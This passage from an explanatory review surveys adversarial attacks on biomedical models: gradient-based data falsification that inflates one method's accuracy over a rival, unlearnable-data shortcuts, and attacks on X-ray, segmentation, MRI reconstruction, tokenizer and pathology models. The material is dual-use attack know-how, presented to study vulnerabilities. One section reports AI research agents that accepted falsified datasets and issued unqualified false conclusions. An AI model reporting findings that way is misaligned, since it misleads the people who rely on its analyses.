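Here g₂′ is the part of the rival's gradient at right angles to the favoured model's, and η, the suppression coefficient, sets how strongly the attack targets the rival. The minus sign in front of η makes this term an evasion step, which raises the rival's loss, so a single change to the data combines an enhancement attack for the favoured model with an evasion attack on the rival. With η = 0.5, the patient ends at (0.752, −0.554). The favoured model's score is still 0.008, while the rival's has dropped to −0.554.

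In the experiments on the four diagnostic groups, the small neural network beat the two linear models by 17 percentage points at best, with a correlation of 0.99 between the original and altered features. The correlation stayed above 0.94 across all the settings the researchers plotted, so some of the stronger versions changed the data more noticeably.

The accuracies that the paper states in its text, all without the suppression term (η = 0), give somewhat different gaps.

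| Favoured model | Rival | λ | Favoured model's accuracy | Rival's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Support vector machine | 0.4 | 90.6% | 76.8% | 13.8 |
| Small neural network | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 77.0% | 62.3% | 14.7 |
| BrainNetCNN | Small neural network | 0.15 | 85.43% | 52.33% | 33.1 |
| Small neural network | BrainNetCNN | 0.15 | 99.27% | 80.16% | 19.1 |

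None of these gaps is 17 points, so that figure must come from a different combination of λ and η.

The losing methods improved as well. The support vector machine's accuracy rose from about 50% on the original data to 76.8% on the altered data. A reader who saw only the altered results would be misled about both methods, and might take the weaker one's respectable score as a sign that the comparison was fair. Raising η limited the rival method's improvement more, but the attack was still less effective than ordinary enhancement, probably because removing the shared part of the gradient weakens it.

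In the most striking comparison, BrainNetCNN was about nine points less accurate than the small neural network on the original data. The researchers altered the data to put BrainNetCNN 33 points ahead, while the small network stayed close to its original accuracy. They could also alter the same data to put the small network 19 points ahead, although about half of that lead was there from the start. Readers of a published comparison between two algorithms on a single dataset could not tell whether the data had been altered to favor one of them.

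BrainNetCNN did better in both of these tests than in the ordinary attack aimed only at BrainNetCNN, even though λ was 0.15 in these tests and 3 in the ordinary attack. The step sizes may not be on the same scale, since the paper describes scaling the gradients to length 1 only for the ordinary attack, so small differences between the two sets of results may not be meaningful.

### How far the results extend

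All these experiments used finished functional connectomes. An attacker who altered the raw scans instead would need changes that survive motion correction, smoothing, averaging within each region and the calculation of thousands of correlations. Rosenblatt and his co-authors expect that the attack would lose some of its strength during this processing, but they did not measure how much. The attack is therefore best established for data that researchers share after processing.

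The researchers also did not test ordinary diagnostic images such as chest X-rays or retinal photographs. In principle, the method applies to any classifier or regression model with an input gradient, including standard image networks. It is unclear whether equally small changes would be enough for these images, because the number of cases and the number of features are both different.

The method-specific attack works against one named rival, while a typical paper on a new algorithm compares it with several. The attack may extend to other rivals, since data altered to favour the neural network over the support vector machine also kept logistic regression's score low (77.8%, against 76.8% for the support vector machine). But both rivals are linear models and tend to rely on similar features. An attacker trying to hold back several very different methods at once would be able to use less of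 the favoured model's gradient.

The evidence for the gradient-based enhancement attack currently comes from one team and two brain-imaging datasets. No other research group appears to have published a replication, and no study appears to have extended the attack to other biomedical data, even though the team has released its code. The code for *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* also includes a short version for trying the earlier attack on one's own data.

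*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) uses a similar method for the opposite purpose, to stop companies from training models on people's photographs without permission. Huang and colleagues added noise that lowers the training loss, as an enhancement attacker does, so that a network would learn the noise and neglect the real content of the pictures. Noise that raises the loss, as in an evasion attack, did not prevent learning when they calculated it separately for each picture.

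Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation*, applied the idea to medical images. They altered only the training images, then tested the models on untouched ones. On a set of blood-cell images, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 17.4%. The noise could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels out of 255, far more than the single level that defeated the diagnostic models in the evasion experiments by Ma's team.

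Liu and colleagues also tried a cruder version, in which they gave each category its own random patch. This resembles the *Patterns* method, with categories in place of scores, and it cut accuracy on the blood-cell images to 27.8%. Rosenblatt's team had said the earlier method could not handle classification. The patch result suggests that this claim is too strong, and that an attacker could invent one pattern for each diagnosis without using a gradient.

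These models failed because the test images lacked the noise that the networks had learned to rely on. An enhancement attacker would add matching noise to the test images, which would probably raise accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their results suggest but do not show that enhancement attacks would work on medical images. They also found that their method worked poorly on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, a large public collection, accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 70.5%, even at 16 grey levels. Networks may learn planted noise less readily from some kinds of image than from others.

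In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied what happens after someone publishes a falsified dataset. They altered open datasets on five social and technical topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They added invented rows, changed columns to create or reverse a relationship, and wrote misleading descriptions of the files. They used no gradients and no biomedical data. They then asked AI research agents (programs that find and analyse data on their own) to investigate each topic, without mentioning any dataset.

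In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report supported the false conclusion without any caveat, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Datasets altered to show no effect misled the agents about as often as datasets altered to exaggerate one. These changes were much cruder than a gradient-based enhancement, and they were meant to produce a false conclusion about the world rather than a false accuracy score. But the agents could compare the altered data with the originals, and Gyevnár and colleagues found that the agents sometimes questioned the original and accepted the fake.

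## Why are such small changes enough?

An enhancement attack makes thousands of tiny changes, each chosen to move the classifier's score in the same direction. A linear classifier sums its weighted features, so the effects of these changes add up. This happened when the attacker changed each pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level. The effect is even easier to measure in connectomes, because Rosenblatt and colleagues fixed the length of the whole vector of changes to each person's connectome, not the size of the change to each edge.

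### How tiny changes add up

The length of a push is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the Philadelphia data, a length of 2 was enough to bring accuracy close to 100%. In a connectome with 268 regions and 35,778 edges, a push of that length changes each edge by an average (root mean square) of

2 / √35,778 ≈ 0.011

The rest of this calculation is an illustration with assumed values, not a result from the experiment. Suppose that the values in one person's table have a standard deviation of 0.25, that each edge also varies between people by 0.25, and that the edges vary independently. If the push has no relation to the original values, the altered table correlates with the original at

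1 / √(1 + (0.011 / 0.25)²) ≈ 0.999

Suppose the attacker shifts every table in one group by 2 units in some direction, and every table in the other group by 2 units in the opposite direction, so that the group averages move 4 units further apart. Two people's tables typically differ by about 67 units, because small differences on every edge add up, so a shift of 2 is hard to notice. But along any single direction, people's tables vary with a standard deviation of only 0.25. The added gap of 4 units is 16 times that, so a classifier that used this direction would almost never make a mistake.

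A random push of the same length would typically move a person only 0.011 units along the direction that the classifier uses.

How well the changes are hidden depends on the number of edges. In the next table, the push stays at 2 and the standard deviation at 0.25, and only the number of brain regions, which determines the number of edges, changes.

| Regions | Edges | Typical change per edge | Correlation with the original |
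|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.096 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.028 | 0.994 |
| 268 | 35,778 | 0.011 | 0.999 |

With 10 regions, anyone who compared the two tables would see the difference, but with 268, the tables stay almost identical even though the groups are separated just as much.

Real edges are correlated, which weakens the effect. For example, two edges that share a brain region share a time series, so they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose every pair of edges had a correlation of just 0.01, and the attacker raised all the edges by the same amount in one group and lowered them in the other. Even before the attack, people would vary along that direction with a standard deviation of about 4.7 units, so a gap of 4 units would leave the groups overlapping heavily.

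An attacker who follows a classifier's gradient partly avoids this problem. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed a simplified case in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same spread in both. The best classifier then has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ

where *μ* is half the difference between the class averages and *Σ* is the table of variances and covariances. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. The gradient therefore leans towards directions in which people differ little, where a short push has the most effect. With 245 people and 35,778 edges, a classifier can estimate those variances only roughly, so the 16-fold gap is best read as an upper limit for this set of assumptions.

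Deep networks can behave almost linearly over short distances, even though they are not linear overall. Carlini and Wagner moved 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small photographs in a straight line from the original to the altered version, and recorded the logit of the wrong answer along the way. The logit rose nearly in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9.

### Patterns that people cannot see

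The arithmetic explains how faint changes can move a score, but not why a network trained on unaltered data would give weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these patterns often help predict the label. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

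average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if its average correlation with the label stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse that correlation with a change too small for people to notice.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to test whether such features exist. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A person would see a dog labelled "cat" and conclude that the label was wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

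The fresh network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had picked the new labels at random. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%. In a harder version, the researchers changed the labels by a fixed rule, so all pictures from one category received the same wrong label. Relying on the visible content of the pictures would now lead to wrong answers, but the fresh network was still right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned from the faint alterations, and those alterations must have resembled something in real photographs.

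This also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network often does so in the other. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

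Researchers have also built adversarial examples that exploit no predictive pattern in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good internal representations from them alone.

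An enhancement attack doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the attacker creates a predictive pattern instead of looking for one. The attack only requires that classifiers use a pattern that faint, and research on unlearnable data gives the clearest evidence that they do.

### When the noise gives away the label

Huang's team had made photographs unlearnable by adding noise that lowers the training loss, and had shown that networks learn this noise and neglect the picture. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the noise produced by several published methods, gave each piece the label of its picture, and fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. The classifier matched between 91.5% and 100% of the labels, compared with 49.9% for the same kind of classifier fitted to the original pictures.

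The noise therefore works as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts can also arise naturally, as when a network recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing.

Yu and colleagues then made a shortcut without using a model or gradients. They gave each category its own random point in a high-dimensional space and scattered more points around it. They turned each scattered point into a faint pattern of 8 by 8 pixel blocks and added the patterns to the pictures in that category. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for noise calculated with a network. A network trained on the result correctly classified 13.5% of untouched test pictures, down from 94.7%.

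The blocks were necessary. When the researchers let the noise vary from pixel to pixel, a network trained with the usual random cropping and flipping still did well, presumably because this scrambled the pattern. Connectomes lack this protection because researchers don't crop or flip them, and each edge always occupies the same place in the table.

Even noise that raises a trained network's loss can become a shortcut. Huang's team found that this noise did not prevent learning when they calculated it separately for each picture, but a stronger version, made with 250 small steps per picture, cut accuracy to 6.25% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. That is worse than guessing, probably because the network learned to associate faint traces of one category with the label of another. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) used only linear classifiers to make unlearnable data, which again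 suggests that the shortcut can be very simple.

An enhancement attack adds the same kind of pattern for a different purpose. For a linear classifier with two groups, the attack shifts the data of everyone in a group in nearly the same direction, so the shifts are about as easy to separate as a pattern can be. This fits the finding that data altered for one type of classifier raised the accuracy of the others.

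The gain disappears on new patients because the attacker used each person's diagnosis to choose the push. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so nobody can know which push to add, and anyone who already knew the diagnosis would not need the classifier. In the illustration above, the 4-unit gap between the groups exists only in the altered dataset.

The classifier's performance would then depend on what else it had learned. The relabelling experiments suggest that if the attacker's classifier had found real patterns, as it had when predicting sex in the Philadelphia data, exaggerating those patterns might leave a later classifier with some skill. The shortcut experiments suggest a worse outcome, in which the classifier learns the planted pattern instead of the real ones and does worse than one trained on unaltered data. Rosenblatt and colleagues trained and tested only on altered data, so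 their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. For the four diagnostic groups, performance could not have fallen much, because the classifiers trained on unaltered data had barely beaten a program that ignored the scans.

Leaving some of the training data unaltered can limit the damage. When Yu and colleagues added noise to 80% of the training pictures, the network scored 86.3% on clean pictures, almost the same as a network trained only on the clean 20%. It had learned the real content from the clean training pictures and almost nothing from the noisy ones.

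### Textures and oversized networks

Diagnostic images have as many pixels as ordinary photographs of the same size, so high dimensionality alone cannot make medical models more vulnerable than other image models. Ma and colleagues nevertheless concluded that medical models are easier to attack, after their PGD attack with ε = 1/255 cut accuracy to below 1% on all three medical tasks. However, the X-ray model was weak even before the attack. It classified 94.0% of unaltered images correctly, but its AUC was only 0.61, so it was little better than chance at ranking people with a collapsed lung above people without one.

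Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that biological tissue is full of fine detail, and a network may respond to detail that has nothing to do with the disease. Their saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss depends on each part of an image, had much larger sensitive areas for some medical images than for photographs of everyday objects. They consider this explanation only partial, because some ordinary photographs also have complex textures.

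They put more weight on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, while their medical tasks had only two. They altered example images step by step in two directions, by up to 8/255, and plotted the loss at each point. The loss rose steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around ordinary photographs, so a small change to a medical image could raise the loss a lot. They attributed the steepness to using a large network for a simple task, but did not train a smaller one to check.

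Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) made that check in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The table gives accuracy for three of the five networks.

| Images | Five-layer, unaltered | ResNet-50, unaltered | Five-layer, after PGD | ResNet-8, after PGD | ResNet-50, after PGD |
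|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 96.4% | 96.9% | 88.4% | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Skin | 96.4% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| OCT | 96.3% | 95.2% | 78.4% | 55.9% | 36.1% |

The small network lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images and withstood the attack far better. However, the researchers reported each type of image at the budget where the best and worst networks differed most, so these gaps are the most favourable available. Some design difference other than size probably matters too, because ResNet-8 has only three more layers than the small network but got just 15.1% of the altered X-rays right.

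Results with the same network can also vary widely. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked ResNet-50 models on retinal, chest and skin tasks like those used by Ma and colleagues. The skin model's accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.01, but the retinal model lost only about 3% of its accuracy at the same ε. The chest model was still right 80.5% of the time at ε = 0.32, a change big enough to ruin the image. That result is more likely to reflect a failed attack, or a model that gave nearly every patient the more common answer, than true robustness.

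### Are medical models really easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues compared their budget of 1/255 with a figure of more than 8/255 for photographs of everyday objects. They took the second figure from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), but the two experiments measured different things.

The attacks on the medical models were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. The 8/255 figure refers to targeted attacks, in which Kurakin and colleagues tried to make the network choose the category it considered least likely out of 1,000. This is harder because the network must mistake a sled dog for something like an aeroplane, rather than for another breed of sled dog. Their untargeted one-step attack halved the network's accuracy at 2/255, the smallest budget they tried. Their step-by-step attacks were also weaker at small budgets, with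 only two or three steps at 2/255, while Ma and colleagues used 20.

A fairer figure was available at the time from Carlini and Wagner, who attacked the same photograph network, Inception v3, and looked for the smallest change that would fool it on each of 1,000 images. They succeeded on every image. The table gives the largest change to any pixel, averaged across the images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

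| Goal of the attack | Average change needed | In grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 0.004 | about 1 |
| A wrong answer chosen at random | 0.006 | about 1.5 |
| The least likely answer | 0.01 | about 2.5 |

For untargeted attacks, the photograph network was therefore about as fragile as the medical ones, and most of the apparent eightfold difference disappears. The match is not exact, because 0.004 is an average and some photographs needed larger changes, while a budget of 1/255 was enough to make the medical models misclassify nearly every image. Ma and colleagues also scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, so if they measured ε on that scale, their budget was only half a grey level. On the other hand, Inception v3 takes larger images, which gives the attacker about 1.8 times as many values to change.

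The number of categories also complicates the comparison. When Ma and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with two, three and four categories, a one-step attack at 0.3/255 reduced their accuracy to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0%, respectively. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* reports the same tendency. A network with 1,000 categories should therefore be easier to fool than one with two, regardless of what the images show.

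*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes medical models as much less stable than models for ordinary photographs. It cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI after changes of 0.004. Those figures show that the medical models are fragile, but 0.004 is also the average change that was enough to fool the photograph network.

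*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) compared models trained on seven collections of radiology images (X-rays, CT and MRI) with models trained on four collections of ordinary images. Every model chose between two categories, and all the images had the same size and brightness scale. The researchers trained the same six networks on equal numbers of images, between 500 and 1,750, and attacked them all with the fast gradient sign method at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The attacks typically raised the loss more in the radiology models.

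The difference does seem real, at least for radiology and one-step attacks. Network size alone cannot easily explain it, because the ordinary tasks were also simple and used the same large networks. For example, distinguishing handwritten digits is hardly a harder task for a ResNet-50 than finding fluid around a lung.

Konz and Mazurowski propose a property of the data that they call label sharpness. It measures how similar two images can be while having different labels:

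K = largest value of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ over pairs of images

where the labels are 0 or 1 and ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the images. A cat and a lorry look very different, but a small tumour may be all that separates a cancerous breast scan from a healthy one. The radiology collections had a typical sharpness of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, against 1 × 10⁻⁴ for ordinary images, so their closest pairs with different labels were about two and a half times nearer to each other. A network that separates such close pairs has to change its answer over a short distance, which leaves an attacker less distance to cover.

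Across the eleven collections, the correlation between label sharpness and damage from the attack ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, depending on the network, at an attack strength of 1/255. At 8/255, the range fell to between 0.18 and 0.58. These are moderate correlations from a small number of collections, and other differences between radiology and ordinary images could contribute.

Skin images, one of the three types that Ma and colleagues attacked, are a partial exception to the difference between medical and ordinary images. Konz and Mazurowski measured their label sharpness at about 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the range of ordinary images. Depending on the network, the skin models' resistance to attack was either between that of the radiology models and that of the models trained on ordinary images, or close to the latter.

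## Which imaging models are vulnerable?

Researchers have used gradient attacks against every main type of medical imaging model, including models that diagnose, outline organs, rebuild scans from raw scanner data, read tissue slides and answer questions about an image. The damage depends heavily on the task and on what the attacker knows, and some of the most striking recent figures come from weak experiments.

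### Chest X-ray classifiers

The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* uses an image generator to redraw the whole X-ray instead of changing its pixels directly. The generator, Stable Diffusion, is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise, guided by a text prompt. The software compresses the X-ray and adds noise, which the generator then removes using the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is an invented word. The classifier classifies the result, and the gradient of its loss passes back through the generator to the part that processes the text. The software adjusts that part until the redrawn X-ray gets a wrong diagnosis. The attack doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, but it favours images that resemble the original.

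The researchers attacked three networks on two tasks: recognising atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and recognising 15 chest diseases at once. The table gives AUC.

| Task | Network | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
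| 15 diseases | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 diseases | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 diseases | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in all six cases. PGD barely affected two of the atelectasis models, although white-box PGD had made similar networks misclassify nearly every image in experiments by Finlayson's and Ma's teams. The PGD settings were probably weak, which would make the diffusion attack look stronger by comparison. The paper also doesn't report how well the classifiers performed on X-rays that the generator had redrawn with an ordinary prompt, so the redrawing itself may account for some of the drop in performance.

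A clinician compared the redrawn X-rays with the originals and kept the diagnosis for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of those in the 15-disease task. In the other 26.2% of the 15-disease images, the attack may have changed what the X-ray shows, so a different answer from the model is not clearly a mistake.

Simple defences hardly helped. For the EfficientNet model that covers 15 diseases, blurring the images raised AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Retraining the model with altered images raised AUC to 0.536 at best, far below the 0.799 on unaltered images.

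### Models that turn images into codes

In some newer systems, a component called a tokenizer converts the image into a series of codes from a fixed set. Another model can then classify the codes directly, turn them back into a picture and classify that, or use them to answer questions about the image.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked four tokenizers with 256 each of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Their supervised attack used the correct diagnosis and the gradient of the model that classifies the rebuilt image. Their label-free attack used only the tokenizer's published weights to push its internal description of each part of the image past the point where the code for that part changes, and then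 further. The table gives the average AUC.

| Tokenizer | Rebuilt picture: unaltered | Supervised | Label-free | Codes: unaltered | Supervised | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |

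The supervised attack ruined diagnosis from the reconstructed image but did much less harm to diagnosis from the codes. The codes may still be vulnerable, because the attack used only the image classifier's gradient. An attack that used the code classifier's gradient would probably do more harm to diagnosis from the codes.

The label-free attack harmed MedITok most, the only one of the four tokenizers trained on medical images. MedITok also gave the best results on unaltered images. UniTok has the same design but was trained on general images, and its performance fell far less. Training on medical images therefore did not protect MedITok, though other differences in training could explain the gap between the two.

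Changing the codes was not enough to cause the damage. A control version of the attack, which stopped pushing on each code once it changed, still changed 99.3% of MedITok's codes but lowered the AUC only to 0.868. The full attack changed about as many codes but moved the internal description roughly twice as far.

Loughzali's team then tried the label-free attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and used MedITok in this test. With changes of up to 4/255, only 1% of its answers remained correct, compared with 98% under the control version. LLaVA-Med misclassified a healthy retina as having advanced diabetic retinopathy and a malignant skin lesion as benign. The test used only 20 images from each collection.

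None of the six defences tested protected both the pictures and the codes. At 4/255, adding random noise to the pixels raised MedITok's AUC on the codes from 0.104 to 0.828, but it barely helped VQ-16 or FSQ. Retraining the part of MedITok that rebuilds the picture raised the AUC on pictures from 0.697 to 0.869 but left the codes unprotected. When the attacker took this retraining into account, the AUC on pictures fell to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ.

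### Segmentation

A segmentation model labels every point in a scan, for example to outline a liver or a tumour. An attacker tries to make that outline wrong. Researchers usually measure the outline's accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 100%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on six models, using four collections of three-dimensional scans. The models were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of the image; transformers, which can relate distant parts of the image directly; and Mamba models, which do something similar with less computing.

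The researchers used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They also used a frequency attack, which alters the scan's coarse and fine patterns rather than each point separately. The table shows the results on abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs. For the last column, they computed the frequency attack on UNet and tried it on the other models.

| Model | Type | Dice, unaltered | Points lost to PGD | Points lost to frequency attack | Points lost to transferred frequency attack |
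|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Convolutional | 75.7 | 43.7 | 56.2 | – |
| SegResNet | Convolutional | 80.8 | 60.7 | 58.8 | 46.5 |
| UNETR | Transformer | 72.5 | 24.5 | 45.9 | 27.0 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.1 | 23.1 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| UMamba-B | Mamba | 78.4 | 48.3 | 61.7 | 49.4 |
| UMamba-E | Mamba | 77.1 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 |

Random noise lowered these models' scores by less than one point on average. PGD changes computed on UNet lowered the other five models' scores by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 43.4 for the frequency attack. A developer who tested only transferred PGD would wrongly conclude that the models were safe from outside attackers.

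The frequency attack was not always stronger. On MRI scans of the heart, the average drop was 61.5 points under white-box PGD and 33.0 under the frequency attack. The two attacks also limit changes to the image in different ways, so their budgets are not directly comparable.

### MRI reconstruction

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, and software calculates the picture from them. Scanners often skip some measurements to save time, and neural networks can help fill in the missing data. Someone who alters the raw measurements may be able to make such a network add something to the image that is not in the patient.

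Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to add a short white line to knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection. Their attack minimises the difference between the marked area and a version with the line drawn in, plus the change to the rest of the picture. It could change each raw value by at most 0.000001, but this limit is in the units of the scanner data, so it can't be compared with a limit on pixel changes.

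Images made from the altered measurements without a neural network looked the same as the originals, with a structural similarity of 1.00 (identical). Images made with neural networks changed more; for brain scans, the average similarity between images from before and after the attack was 0.98 with a network called VarNet and 0.68 with a UNet.

VarNet's figure is consistent with a small added detail. The UNet's is too low to be explained by a short line alone, so the attack probably damaged other parts of many images, which a radiologist might notice. Buğday and colleagues did not test whether radiologists would. They added only lines, but suggest the same method could add a realistic cartilage tear to an image of a healthy knee. They found that standard measures of image quality could not reliably separate false images from faithful ones.

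An attacker who does not care what the false detail looks like can search for the small change to the measurements that alters the picture most. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) uses PGD for this search. It is unclear whether hospitals could avoid the problem by returning to older reconstruction methods that do not use neural networks. According to Buğday and colleagues, most studies suggest that the older methods are more stable, but some found them vulnerable too.

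### What makes an attack transfer

Medical models often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of ordinary photographs. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues tested whether sharing this starting point helps an attacker who designs the attack on a substitute model. They let the attack change each pixel by at most about two and a half grey levels out of 255, and trained the target and the substitute on the same images. The table shows the target's AUC before and after the attack.

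| Starting point of target and substitute | Network design | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ImageNet | Same | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Both random | Same | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Target ImageNet, substitute random | Same | 0.94 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
| Both ImageNet | Different | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
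| Both random | Different | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |

For retinal photographs, a transferred attack was as destructive as a white-box one when both networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet. Sharing this starting point mattered more than sharing a design, since two different designs pre-trained on ImageNet were more vulnerable than two identical designs that started from random weights. Pre-training increased vulnerability less for chest X-rays and reduced it for tissue. The increase was larger where pre-training improved accuracy more, which was most for retinas and not at all for tissue. This is probably because networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the new task, and so stay more alike.

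For chest X-rays and tissue images, as for retinal photographs, a substitute of the same design but trained on different patients worked much less well. A difference in design mattered even more for these two types of image.

Hospitals with few images of their own face a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack when deciding whether to use pre-training. Bortsova's team trained target models on a tenth of the images and attacked them with substitute models trained on other patients. On unaltered retinal photographs and X-rays, pre-trained targets were clearly more accurate than targets that had started from random weights. Under attack, the pre-trained targets did worse, because the attack hardly affected the others.

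In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) studied transfer on a larger scale, with seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They found almost no correlation between each attack's success rate and three measures of how much the image had changed. Among convolutional networks, transferred attacks succeeded 75.5% to 79.0% of the time, although the largest budget was 16 times the smallest. They conclude that success rate alone describes an attack poorly.

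A simpler explanation is that the networks were already failing. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images, so the networks had never learned the diagnoses. The researchers then counted every wrong answer as a successful attack. Random guessing among the seven skin conditions in one of their collections would be wrong about 86% of the time without any attack. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about whether attacks transfer between working diagnostic models.

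### Digital pathology

The best recent evidence on transfer comes from tissue slides. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of images and then reused for many tasks. Each model turned an image of a small square of tissue into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier used to name the type of tissue.

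The researchers made one fixed pattern to add to every image, rather than computing a new change for each. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make the model's numerical outputs for the altered squares as different as possible from those for the originals. This took about 13 minutes with 900 images and one model, UNI2-h. No pixel changed by more than 20/255.

On new images of colorectal tissue, the pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h from about 97% to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine tissue types. It also reduced accuracy with models that were not used to make it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. On images of six tumour types from another collection, the pattern reduced accuracy by about 20%.

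The pattern transferred better to other models when the researchers randomly hid parts of it and ignored some of the model's internal signals while calculating it. Without these steps, it did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the others. It had probably fitted the substitute model too closely, as with PGD in Bortsova's retinal tests.

A change of up to 20 grey levels is large. Wang and colleagues describe the altered squares as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test of this with pathologists. They also tested only small squares of tissue, while many diagnostic systems combine squares from a whole slide. Wang and colleagues expect the damage to carry over to those systems but have not measured it.

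### Models that combine images and text

Models that describe a scan in words are harder to score than classifiers because their answers can be partly wrong. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far each attack changed the diagnosis while keeping the answer medically plausible. A score of 0 means the attack failed.

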